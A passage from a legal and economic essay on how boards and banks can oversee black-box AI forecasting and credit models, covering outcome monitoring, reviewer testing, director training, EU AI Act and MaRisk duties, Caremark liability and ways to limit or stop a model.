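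A board can avoid the wait by using other companies' outcomes. If the supplier has forecast the valuations of 400 companies that later went public, those forecasts are enough for the test. The directors should ask whether the supplier made them before the offerings, since a model usually looks more accurate on its training data than on new cases. They should also ask whether the list includes every forecast or only the successful ones.

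### Outcomes that come late or never

A lender may receive hundreds of outcomes a month from maturing three-year loans, but they show how well the model assessed applicants three years ago. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, notes that changed circumstances, technical innovations and new preferences reach an AI only after a delay. Monitoring adds a further delay because the lender discovers the resulting errors only when borrowers default. According to Oxford Law Blogs, a system that worked when a company introduced it may misbehave eighteen months later. By then, none of the three-year loans approved using such a system would have reached maturity.

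The lender can shorten the delay by counting missed payments in the first six months, or by comparing the incomes and debts of this month's applicants with those in the training data. The lender can notice a change in the applicants immediately, though such a change does not prove that the model is making more errors.

The model may also change. Strohn points out that self-learning systems learn by trial and error, constantly adjust what they have learned, and may make errors beyond tolerable limits. Last year's results are then only indirect evidence about this year's version. If a supplier releases a new version every January, a board that makes four decisions a year will have only four outcomes for each version.

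Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 applicants and recommends lending to 700 and refusing 300. The lender follows every recommendation, and 35 of the 700 borrowers default, which is the tolerated 5%. If 60 of the refused applicants would have repaid, the model was wrong about 95 people in total. If 240 would have repaid, it was wrong about 275. The lender's records are identical in both cases, so it could keep using a model that turns away 240 good customers.

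The lender can check the model's refusals by approving a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse. Some of them will probably default, and the lender has to accept those losses to get the information. Before introducing a new model, the lender can also run it alongside the existing procedure without following its recommendations. Loan officers will then approve some applicants whom the model would have refused. However, the officers will have chosen the most convincing of these applicants, whose repayment record will therefore make the model's refusals look less accurate than they were.

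A board that abandons a share offering because of a low forecast never learns what investors would have paid. If it goes ahead and sets the price to match the forecast of €650 million, the sale may appear to confirm the forecast even if investors would have paid more. A sharp rise in the share price on the first day of trading would suggest that the offer price was too low.

### Errors that an average hides

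A lending model with an overall error rate of 5% on 10,000 completed loans may have an error rate of 4% for 9,500 employees and 24% for 500 self-employed borrowers. Calculating the rate for each group would reveal the problem, but a small group may take years to produce enough outcomes. Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. If the lender divides its borrowers into 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, it should expect about one false alarm even if the model works equally well for everyone.

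Martini proposes control algorithms, programs that search a system's results for anomalies, especially signs of discrimination. He would also give supervisory authorities access to the system the operator actually uses, because outsiders find it hard to prove that a scoring formula disadvantages a group. He cites OpenSCHUFA, a large campaign to collect data about German credit scores, which soon reached its limits because it had too little data, and the data were not diverse enough.

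When the error is discrimination, the law might not allow a lender to accept any rate of error. Langenbucher describes a bank whose lending model does not use gender but may use first names as a substitute for it. The board might argue that the extent of the problem is a known unknown and weigh the expected profit against the risk of litigation. She rejects this because a board is not allowed to estimate the probability that its model breaks the law and then proceed if the risk seems acceptable. The board's duties instead depend on how courts interpret the discrimination rules, which might require only that the bank exclude protected characteristics from the inputs, or might prohibit black-box models for this purpose.

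Monitoring can still help, because the bank can compare approval rates for men and women without waiting to see who repays. If the rates differ sharply, the bank has to find out why, even if defaults are well below the tolerated rate.

### Monitoring the reviewers

The easiest figure to collect about reviewers is the share of recommendations they override, but a low override rate alone doesn't show whether they catch the model's errors. Suppose loan officers at two lenders each review 1,000 recommendations and override 20. At one lender, the model was wrong 20 times and the officers caught every error. At the other, it was wrong 100 times, and the officers overrode two of the wrong recommendations and 18 of the right ones, which is no better than they would have done on average by choosing 20 cases at random.

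A lender can tell these situations apart by adding past applications that carry deliberately wrong recommendations to the officers' ordinary work. It also needs test cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them.

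If the officers override 60 of 100 inserted errors, the lender can estimate their hit rate at 60%, with a margin of about ten percentage points. With only 20 inserted errors, the margin would be more than 20 points. A lender that inserts an error into one case in 200 needs 20,000 reviews to insert 100. It can get results sooner by inserting errors more often, but this may make the officers more alert than usual. Crude errors, such as a recommendation to lend to someone with no income, would also make the estimated hit rate too high.

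The lender can then calculate whether the review improves accuracy. Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time. If the officers correct 60% of its errors but also override 5% of its right recommendations, the review lowers accuracy from 95% to 93.25%. The lender could then have the officers review only the kinds of cases in which their overrides are usually right.

### The AI Act's monitoring duties

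The AI Act divides monitoring between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, and assess whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

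Article 26(5), one of the postponed rules on high-risk systems, requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If a deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks fulfil the basic duty to monitor by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

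The division makes sense because a provider can pool results from many customers, while an individual deployer is more likely to learn what happened in each case. The Act also requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, so deployers can compare it with their own results. But it does not set a tolerated error rate or a minimum number of outcomes. The duty to suspend concerns harm to people, so a lender whose model approves too many bad loans may lose a lot of money without having to suspend it under Article 26(5). The monitoring duties, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, do not cover a board's forecast of its own company's share price.

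### What a good record justifies

Strohn argues that nobody can validly estimate the risk of a self-learning system in advance, because nobody can see inside the black box. For a model that does not change during use, a trial run can provide such an estimate without that access. A lender that has found a 5% error rate in thousands of similar loans can reasonably expect about the same rate next month if conditions stay the same. It can include the expected losses in its interest rates and treat the remaining errors as a known unknown.

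A model's record does not show that any particular recommendation is right. Kreditech's model would have wrongly counted the online casino's font against a typesetter. Even if the model had an excellent record, nobody could tell from it that he was one of the errors. If the lender refused him, his case would never appear in its statistics on defaults. The lender can accept such errors because its profits on other loans cover the cost, but the typesetter still has no loan. A board that takes its company public only once also has no later cases to make up for a mistake.

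Directors can still use the supplier's record to decide how much weight to give a forecast. Langenbucher argues that a pharmaceutical company considering an investment based on AlphaFold's protein structures should care about how reliable and testable the results are, and what it would cost to check them again. The company can also test the structure that interests it before spending more money. A forecast of what investors will pay is harder to test, so the board has to rely more on the supplier's record.

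American law gives such a record more weight. Delaware's Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 judgment, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's risks. According to *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, directors must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise a model but do not have to understand its internal mechanics. The post explains that courts ask whether the company had procedures for validation and periodic review, rather than assessing the quality of the algorithm, and that a board that never reconsiders its reliance on a model may lose the protection of section 141(e).

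Under ISION, a record of accurate forecasts is mainly evidence of the adviser's competence, which is a separate condition from the plausibility check. A director who can prove that the model was right about 95% of earlier offerings has a good reason to consult it, but she has not yet shown that she examined the forecast of €650 million for her own company.

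## Familiarisation: teaching reviewers how the model works

A director who cannot find out why the model forecast €650 million can still learn how it works in general, what data it uses and where it tends to fail. Several legal scholars want directors to acquire this knowledge, a process called familiarisation here. It should help them recognise when even a model with a good record is unreliable.

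### What directors would have to learn

Möslein's version requires the most technical knowledge. According to Langenbucher, he wants the board to remain *Herr des Verfahrens* (master of the process) and calls on directors to develop a command of the technology.

German lawyers already use the phrase "master of the process" for ordinary delegation. A board that hands work to others remains master of the process as long as it keeps overall control. It controls employees through the employer's right to give instructions, and outside firms through comparable rights to terminate the contract. A board can also terminate a model's licence, but it cannot tell a neural network to put less weight on the credit rating next time, as it could tell an analyst.

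Langenbucher calls her own version cognitive cooperation. She says directors should learn how an AI "thinks", meaning how it calculates probabilities, partly by comparing a new case with similar cases in its data. A lending model rates applicants more highly the more they resemble past borrowers who rarely defaulted, and a hiring model ranks candidates by patterns in old personnel data. Directors who know this can ask whether the past cases are a good guide to the present one.

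Reviewers should also know what such a model lacks. Langenbucher notes that developers find it hard to build human background knowledge into most models, so a forecast may leave out something any person would consider obvious. The models generalise from examples. They do not deduce consequences from a rule unless someone programs it in, or infer the best explanation of a surprising fact. Linardatos, another German scholar, considers this emphasis on the differences between people and machines needlessly hostile to technology, a criticism Langenbucher finds inadequate.

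Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, start from the duty to consult AI that Möslein expects boards to face, which they call the AI judgment rule. Directors who must use AI also need to know when it is of little help. Probabilities are useful when there are relevant data, but not when the past is a poor guide to the present, such as when an unprecedented geopolitical event disrupts a supply chain. Even where data exist, they may explain only part of the result. In executive hiring, 70% of the variation in later performance remains unexplained.

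Helleringer and Möslein call for targeted training of directors because some studies have found that people are bad at combining AI advice with their own reasoning and tend to rely on it completely, especially when numbers are involved. They add that training would support the independence the law expects of board members. But the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment ignored advice that would have earned them more money. A course that only warned such people about AI's mistakes would probably make their decisions worse.

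Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani, professors at Bocconi University in Milan, propose making familiarisation a condition of legal protection for directors, Board Agenda reports. The business judgment rule would protect only directors who can show that they engaged critically with the tools they used and documented their reasons for relying on them. Directors would not have to write code, but they "must know which questions to ask and how to interpret the answers". A director who followed an excellent model without understanding it could therefore lose the rule's protection.

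### A lending model from before the pandemic

Suppose a bank trained a model on loans it made between 2012 and 2019. In April 2020, the model forecasts that 3% of the bank's loans to restaurants will default. A director who knows only that the model has been accurate for years has no reason to object. But if she has learned that it compares borrowers with similar ones from the past, she can see the problem and reject the forecast without knowing any of the model's weights. The government did not order restaurants to close in any of the training years, and nobody programmed the model to account for the revenue that closed restaurants lose.

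However, she does not know the right figure. She would naturally guess that far more than 3% will default, but in Germany company insolvencies fell in 2020, partly because the government paid out aid and suspended the duty to file for insolvency. A director who replaced 3% with 20% might have been further from the truth than the model, at least for the first year.

She also has to notice that circumstances have changed. A lockdown is obvious, but many changes are easy to miss. Before 2008, an American mortgage lender could have known that its data came from years of rising house prices and still not have worried, because it did not expect prices to fall. Her knowledge also does not help with errors unrelated to the pandemic. If the model underrates a dentist because his application resembles those of past defaulters, nothing she has learned about the data will give her a reason to check his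 file.

A reviewer's knowledge of how the model works is most useful for deciding which recommendations to examine closely. Suppose 200 of a bank's next 1,000 loan applications come from restaurants and hotels. The model's recommendations are wrong for 30% of these and 3% of the other 800, so it makes 84 errors and is 91.6% accurate. When loan officers examine an application closely, they override 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

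| What the loan officers do | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 91.6% |
| Examine all 1,000 applications | about 50 | about 92 | 87.5% |
| Examine only restaurants and hotels | 36 | 14 | 93.8% |
| Reverse every recommendation on restaurants and hotels | 60 | 140 | 83.6% |

The same officers do harm if they examine every application, but help if they examine only those the model is likely to get wrong. Even when the model has a known weakness, officers shouldn't override it automatically, because it is still right 70% of the time in the last row. Through monitoring, the bank could eventually learn that the model was failing on restaurants, but only after borrowers had defaulted. A director who understands the data can point the officers to these applications in April 2020.

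A board with a single forecast benefits less from this. It can work out whether its company belongs to a group for which the model is unreliable, and if so, it should give the €650 million forecast less weight and look for other evidence. Even if the company doesn't belong to such a group, the forecast may still be one of the model's errors.

### Understanding without control

Dubovitskaya and Buchholz object that technical knowledge does not put directors in control of the process. Langenbucher reports the objection in a footnote and agrees with it. A director may know exactly which years the training data cover and which kinds of company they leave out, but she still cannot derive the model's figure herself.

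Langenbucher does not think this makes using such models unlawful. In her view, section 76's ban on delegating management decisions does not require directors to master the substance of a forecast. They would breach it only in the largely theoretical case that they gave up their power to decide altogether, for example by adopting rules of procedure under which the board carried out whatever an AI proposed. She therefore treats familiarisation as part of the duty of care in section 93. A board that never asked what data its model used may have prepared its decision carelessly, even though asking would not have given it control over the model's output.

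Möslein could reply that he asks directors to master the process, not the result. Directors who understand a model can choose when to consult it, insist on more suitable data and set a forecast aside when conditions change. They do not control the model's output, but they do not control what a lawyer writes in an opinion either.

This reply works well when the model supplies one consideration among many, but it is weaker when the forecast practically settles the matter, as €650 million does for a company that needs €800 million. Langenbucher quotes the company lawyer Seibt, who wrote that shaping a decision necessarily prejudges it. She agrees that the line between preparing a decision and making it is often artificial. Directors who control only the procedure may then have little left to decide, so the objection is also part of the wider argument about lost authority.

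### Trials with trained doctors

The case for training assumes that people who have learned about AI are better at catching its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

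Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, a trained doctor should have been able to identify these errors. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

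| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six patients, so the effect was probably about twice as large for the three whose recommendations contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the patients with correct recommendations, it chose the right diagnosis for only about 62% of those three. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

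Training therefore did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. But the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The comparison group also received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may be help that the group given errors missed out on, rather than good judgments that the errors spoiled. Only those spoiled judgments count as automation bias on the strict measure. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a related trial with 60 participants, which also trained everyone and varied only their access to a language model.

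Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did vary the training in an older laboratory experiment, in which 24 people operated a simulated industrial process with the help of an automated system that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the system fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, although their checks were still incomplete. This suggests that a course should let people experience a model's errors as well as hear about them. A lender could do this with the past applications and deliberately wrong recommendations that it uses to test its loan officers.

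Lectures and warnings seem less effective. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before they worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot. They still could not reliably tell whether its influence was helping or harming them. Gaudeul and colleagues found no measurable benefit from warning recruiters and bankers that their model might lead them to discriminate.

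A follow-up trial tested whether trained physicians do better with information about the individual case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again used six patients. The recommendations this time came from ChatGPT-5.1, and those for three patients contained deliberate errors. All 72 physicians had AI training. Half of them were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each patient, this half also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers had derived from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were on average 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

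The benchmark figure is general knowledge of the kind familiarisation provides, whereas the traffic light concerns a particular recommendation. The trial tested them together, so it cannot show which one helped. If the benefit came mainly from the traffic light, the physicians had lacked information that no general course could have taught them. The lights also came from other language models, so a physician who followed them was relying on those models' output.

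Knowing the subject may protect reviewers better than knowing how the model works. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did, although nobody had taught them how the supposed AI system worked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent language makes generative models seem more reliable than they are, though the studies it covers did not test this directly. If fluency has this effect, physicians reading ChatGPT's prose may be easier to mislead than directors looking at a bare figure of €650 million.

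None of these trials tests exactly what Langenbucher proposes. The physicians learned about language models in general, but not which data lay behind a recommendation or why those data might not suit the patient. With a forecasting or lending model, directors can compare the training data with their own case, as in the restaurant example. It is not known whether directors would use this knowledge to catch more errors.

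### What the AI Act requires staff to know

Article 4 of the AI Act requires companies to take steps to build their staff's knowledge of AI. Because it applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, it can cover a model that forecasts what investors will pay for the company, which the Act's monitoring duties do not.

The original version of the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI systems on their behalf. Providers and deployers had to consider these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they would use the systems, and the people on whom they would use them.

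The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, weakened the duty. Since 27 July 2026, companies have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, explains that the law no longer requires any specific level of literacy. It adds that the European Commission and the member states must now support companies' efforts, partly through practical examples that the Commission will publish.

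Article 4 is still binding. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model, so companies must make an effort. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), the duty does not include a guarantee that each employee will meet a particular standard.

The old version did not demand a guarantee either, only a company's best efforts. The more important change is that those efforts no longer have to aim at a sufficient level. Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a one-hour video about AI. An authority could previously have objected that this was not enough for people who review a credit model every day. The bank can now answer that the video supported the development of their knowledge. The bank must still consider their existing technical knowledge and experience, so showing every employee the same video might not be enough.

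It is unclear whether Article 4 covers the directors themselves. Members of a German management board are not ordinary employees, but the article also covers other people who deal with the use of AI systems on the company's behalf. A director who bases a decision on a model's forecast is arguably one of them.

Article 26(2) is stricter but applies only to deployers of high-risk systems. They must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. Making an effort is not enough, because the overseers must actually be competent. Article 14 indicates that they should be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias and disregard an output when appropriate, among other things. A loan officer who understands the model but is not allowed to override it lacks the necessary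 authority.

The Omnibus postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules, so it will not apply to most systems that assess people's creditworthiness until December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the Act's main rule on what a bank's loan officers must know, although banking and data protection law may require more.

A certificate from a 20-hour course would probably help a bank show that it complied with Article 4. It would be weaker evidence of competence under Article 26(2), since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed such a course and still made more mistakes when the advice was wrong. The bank would have better evidence if it tested its officers with planted errors after the course.

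## Organisational duties: selecting, testing and confining the model

Organisational duties cover the arrangements around a model rather than each decision made with it. The company has to choose a suitable model, test it, control its data, put competent people in charge, keep records, limit the model's uses and be able to stop using it. Monitoring and familiarisation also depend on these arrangements, because someone has to collect the outcomes and train the reviewers.

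Langenbucher's technical product control is the best-known version of these duties in German company law, and it includes the continual checks described under monitoring. Langenbucher thinks the duties do not differ fundamentally from those for conventional machines. The board must comply with the applicable rules, including the AI Act, and take account of certificates and market standards. It will usually need advice on which AI to choose. A manufacturer buys a hydraulic press in much the same way, and nobody expects its directors to inspect every sheet of metal. But a wrong forecast can be harder to notice than the visibly bent sheets from a badly adjusted press, because it can look just like a correct forecast.

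### The rules for German banks

Section 25a of the Banking Act requires banks to have a proper business organisation, including risk management. BaFin explains what it expects in a circular called MaRisk (minimum requirements for risk management). The current version, BaFin's *MaRisk vom 30.06.2026* (2026), contains a module on models, AT 4.3.4, which expressly covers artificial intelligence and models bought from suppliers. The module does not cover models that fall under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. It was previously numbered AT 4.3.5, and a BaFin comparison shows that its requirements have hardly changed.

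The bank is responsible for choosing its models and must give comprehensible reasons for their assumptions. Before using a model, and regularly afterwards, it must assess whether the model is suitable. To do this, it must know enough about the model's design, especially its main assumptions, parameters and data. The bank also needs rules on how staff use the results and, where relevant, when they may override them.

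The bank must aim for sufficient explainability as well as accuracy. BaFin considers a model explainable if someone can show how its inputs and outputs are related. A bank might meet this modest standard by changing the inputs and recording how the outputs change, without retracing the calculations. How much explanation the bank needs depends on the model's complexity, importance and risks. The module therefore does not ban black-box models, though a bank that knows nothing about its supplier's model would breach it.

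### Choosing the model and the supplier

Suppose a regional bank uses an old scorecard to decide on consumer loans of €10,000 and wants to replace it with a supplier's black-box model. As in the earlier example, the bank earns €500 on a loan that is repaid and loses €8,000 on a default.

The bank first asks each supplier what data it trained its model on, how often it releases new versions and whether it allows inspections. It rejects one model trained only on foreign credit-card customers and another whose supplier refuses to say anything about its training data. This can keep the bank from using a model unsuited to its borrowers, but it cannot show that the remaining models work or that any of them will assess a particular applicant correctly.

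Langenbucher objects to boards that deliberately choose a convenient model, but a bank that compares many models can also mislead itself unintentionally. Suppose it tries 20 models, each on a different sample of 1,000 old loans, and the true default rate among the borrowers each model favours is 5%. By luck alone, the best-looking model will show a default rate of about 3.7% on average. The bank should therefore test the chosen model again on loans that were not used to select it.

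A bank will struggle to fulfil its other duties if its contract does not give it access to information from its supplier. For important outsourced activities, MaRisk requires contractual rights to information, inspection and termination. While preparing the contract, the bank must also decide how much poor performance it would accept. If it rents the model as an online service, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act usually applies instead and has its own rules on contracts. The bank's management remains responsible under either set of rules.

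### Testing before use

The bank ranks 4,000 completed loans, none of which the supplier has seen, once with the scorecard and once with the model. Among the top 3,000 loans in each ranking, 180 defaulted in the scorecard's and 120 in the model's. The default rate falls from 6% to 4%, which turns an average loss of €10 per loan into a profit of €160.

Such a test can show that a model is worse than the method it would replace, or that it fails for a large group of borrowers. Staff can also enter impossible applicants, such as one aged 150, to see whether the software rejects them. Like monitoring, however, the test covers only past borrowers and one version of the model, so the bank has to repeat it whenever the supplier releases a new version.

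The testing that MaRisk requires depends on what the bank is changing. Before entering a new market or offering a new product, the bank generally has to prepare a plan that analyses the risks. MaRisk normally requires a test phase for new trading products, while for lending the requirement depends on the complexity of the business. A new model for an existing loan may not count as a new product, but the bank must still analyse how any major change to its IT systems would affect its controls before making it.

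### Controlling the data

MaRisk requires banks to find and correct weaknesses in the data. If an employee enters a monthly income of €3,000 in the field for annual income, the model will assess the applicant on a twelfth of their actual income. Software that flags annual incomes below €10,000 would catch this error. Comparing entries with the applicant's payslips would also catch errors that the software would miss, such as €23,000 typed instead of €32,000.

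BaFin sets more specific requirements for advanced statistical models that value property and other collateral. These models must use current, high-quality data from a sufficiently large and representative sample, and banks must regularly compare the models' valuations with actual sale prices. For homes, the model must also account for location in enough detail, for example by postcode.

Good data prevent errors caused by wrong or unsuitable inputs, but a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from correct inputs. Cleaning the data also does not help when conditions have changed, as in the restaurant example.

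### Putting people in charge

Employees who deal with the model, and their deputies, need the knowledge and experience their tasks require. MaRisk also assigns responsibility for the quality of the lending process to people outside the front office, the department that brings in new loans. A sales manager with a bonus for lending volume therefore cannot lower the required score on his own. These rules prevent errors caused by conflicts of interest and make somebody responsible for responding to an alarm. However, the people in charge cannot see inside a black-box model either.

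For larger loans, MaRisk requires a second approval from the back office, based on at least a "material plausibility check". As in ISION, the reviewer does not have to repeat the earlier work, but must have access to all the important loan documents and check that the decision is comprehensible and the amount and form of the loan are justifiable. If the two departments disagree, the bank must refuse the loan or refer it to a higher level.

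A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers rely on the same model. Two people who each independently catch 40% of its errors would together catch 64%. If the second approves whatever the first has approved, they still catch only 40%.

The bank may decide that loans posing little risk need only one approval. BaFin says these usually include standardised retail loans, so the €10,000 loans would probably qualify. Banking regulation thus already lets banks skip a second plausibility check where each possible loss is small, whether or not they use a black-box model. This makes organisational duties a more natural substitute for the check in consumer lending than in a decision to take a company public.

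### Documenting reliance

The bank records why it chose the model, how it tested the model, which version it uses and when staff override it. MaRisk requires records that a knowledgeable outsider can follow. These records help the bank notice, for example, that the model has not been retested since the supplier changed it, or that one branch overrides far more recommendations than the others, but they do not correct wrong recommendations.

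Records also protect the directors, who have to prove in court that they did not breach their duties. MaRisk requires the bank to keep its business and control records for only five years, but German law gives banks ten years to claim damages from their managers. A director sued in the eighth year may therefore need a test report that the bank has already destroyed.

In the Vienna master's thesis *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Corporate Governance*, Claus (2026) argues that isolated measures are not enough and treats documentation as the link between the levels of AI governance. For example, the bank's board may have decided to tolerate a default rate of 5%, but the decision has no effect unless the employee who tracks defaults knows the limit and whom to tell when the rate exceeds it.

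### Confining the model to a limited field

If the bank wants to automate lending decisions, MaRisk requires it to specify the products, customer segments and limits for which it allows this. Suppose the bank restricts the model to €10,000 loans to employees and lends no more than €20 million in the first year, or 2,000 loans. If 4% of borrowers default, as in the test, it earns €320,000. If 15% default because the model has a serious flaw, it loses €1.55 million:

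2,000 × (0.85 × 500 − 0.15 × 8,000) = −1,550,000

Even if every borrower defaulted, the loss would be €16 million. The board can work out this figure without knowing how likely the model is to fail.

Confinement therefore offers some protection against errors that no test revealed. It does not prevent errors within the limits or help an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses. The bank also has to keep the limits in place when results are good. If it doubles the lending limit every year because defaults remain low, an undiscovered flaw could eventually cost far more than the board was originally willing to risk.

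A company can also limit the model's role. Langenbucher gives the example of an AI that searches employees' e-mails for suspicious patterns. If its results only prompt an investigation for which the board remains responsible, the board keeps a high degree of ownership. In her contrasting example, a board lets an AI trade securities freely and stops supervising it. A wrong forecast is still a known unknown, but its cost is much harder to estimate than in the AlphaFold example because the AI no longer contributes just one clearly defined part of the decision.

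Strohn accepts unexplainable AI within a limited field, although he is mainly concerned with disclosing the limits. He argues that using an AI that nobody fully controls does not in itself break the law. The management and supervisory boards have to weigh the risks and opportunities, and they have discretion in how they do this. Doing without self-learning AI is the safest choice, and for some companies also the most sensible. But a developer of self-driving cars or medical robots that did without it might lose its market to competitors.

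Strohn would let such a company take the risk if it tells its shareholders and potential investors. It should also tell its business partners. The company must describe where it uses the technology and disclose that the risk there is uncontrollable, but it does not have to explain the black box. Investors can then decide whether to put money in, and cannot later complain about the risks they accepted.

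Disclosure lets investors avoid the risk, but unlike the bank's €20 million limit, it does not reduce the possible loss. It also does little for a loan applicant, who may have no other lender. Strohn's argument that nobody can validly estimate the risk in advance matters less when a company sets a financial limit, because the board then knows the most it can lose on the loans even if it cannot estimate the probability of a loss.

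A board considering a share offering can hardly confine its model in this way. It could sell a smaller stake, but having to abandon that offering might damage the company's reputation just as much as abandoning a larger one. It can instead limit the model's role, for example by using a low forecast only as a reason to ask investors what they would pay.

### Keeping a way to stop the model

The bank decides in advance who may suspend the model, which results trigger a suspension and how it will assess applicants in the meantime. It keeps the old scorecard usable and makes sure the contract lets it leave the supplier. Without these preparations, it might have no other way to process applications and so keep using a model it knows is faulty.

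Stopping the model prevents an error from recurring but does not undo its effects. The bank makes about 40 loans a week, so if missed payments reveal a flaw after six months, it will already have made roughly 1,000 loans. If 15% of these borrowers default, the bank will lose about €775,000, however quickly it then suspends the model.

Speed matters more in securities trading. In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after new trading software was installed incorrectly. The firm had no automatic limit to stop the orders before the losses became so large.

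### Rules borrowed from other fields

Section 80(2) of the German Securities Trading Act addresses this danger by requiring investment firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems with appropriate trading limits, safeguards against erroneous orders and effective emergency arrangements. Firms must also test the systems fully and monitor them properly. The provision does not require anyone to check the plausibility of individual orders, which would be impossible at the speed of computer trading.

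Langenbucher reports that Möslein supports applying these requirements by analogy to boards that use AI. Dany, Zetzsche, and Spindler with his co-author Seidel reject this. The provision supports the analogy because it shows that lawmakers can regulate automated decisions by requiring limits and safeguards, without requiring people to understand each decision. But German courts extend a statute by analogy only if lawmakers left an unintended gap and the interests involved are comparable. The general duty of care in section 93 already applies to boards, so there may be no gap. The provision also protects markets from sudden floods of orders, whereas a board has weeks to consider a share offering and can decide not to proceed.

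Section 25a and MaRisk fit a bank's credit model more closely because they cover lending as well as trading. They do not bind boards outside banking, but a board can use them as a checklist. Separating the people who benefit from a decision from those who check the model makes sense in any company. For example, an investment bank that earns a fee only if a share offering goes ahead should not be the only one to choose and test the forecasting model.

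Using a model can also be compared to delegating work to employees, whom a company must select, instruct and supervise with care. A company can select a model by testing it, much as it selects an applicant through an interview and trial period. The comparison fits instruction less well. A bank can tell an employee to be fair and expect her to ask what this means in an unusual case, but a model needs a measurable target and may meet it in ways the bank did not intend. Supervision also differs, because an employee can report her own doubts. German law lets a board supervise an employee less closely once she has proved reliable. A bank can do the same with a credit model that stays unchanged, but a new version has to be shown to be reliable before the bank can relax its supervision again.

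Delaware's Caremark doctrine, which dates from a 1996 judgment, is less demanding. The Delaware Supreme Court clarified in 2006 that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting or control system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In a 2019 case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people, the court allowed a claim to proceed because the complaint supported the inference that the board had no system for overseeing food safety.

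Under Caremark, the bank's board could be liable if it never arranged to receive reports on its credit model, or if it deliberately ignored reports of rising defaults. It would probably not be liable for approving a poorly designed test in good faith. Caremark therefore gives boards much more reason to have a control system than to make it a good one. Under section 93, by contrast, carelessness can be enough for liability.

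The choice of responsible staff also matters under American law. According to a law firm's comment on Mondaq, directors can rely on AI only through the people who use and validate it, because Delaware's rule on expert advice assumes human expertise and accountability. The firm considers reliance more likely to be reasonable if qualified people have reviewed the output and remain accountable for their recommendations. The board can then question those people, but a validator who cannot explain why the forecast is €650 million has the same problem as the board.

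### Diligence on paper

A bank can complete every step in this sequence without anyone judging a particular application. Suppose it refuses a self-employed translator because the model gives her a low score. Its files contain the reasons for choosing the model, a good test result, clean data, training certificates and an approved list of permitted uses. Yet perhaps nobody considered whether she could repay the loan. The court in ISION wanted to prevent managers from hiding behind an expert opinion obtained for cover, and managers could use extensive documentation of the model in the same way.

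Defenders can answer that the bank did exercise judgment when it decided the model was good enough for loans of this kind. It relied on thousands of known outcomes, which are better evidence than a loan officer's impression of one applicant. This argument is persuasive if the concern is the bank's profits, but less so for the translator, who wants a decision about herself. It also does little to help the directors considering a share offering, because the law expects them to make that particular decision themselves.

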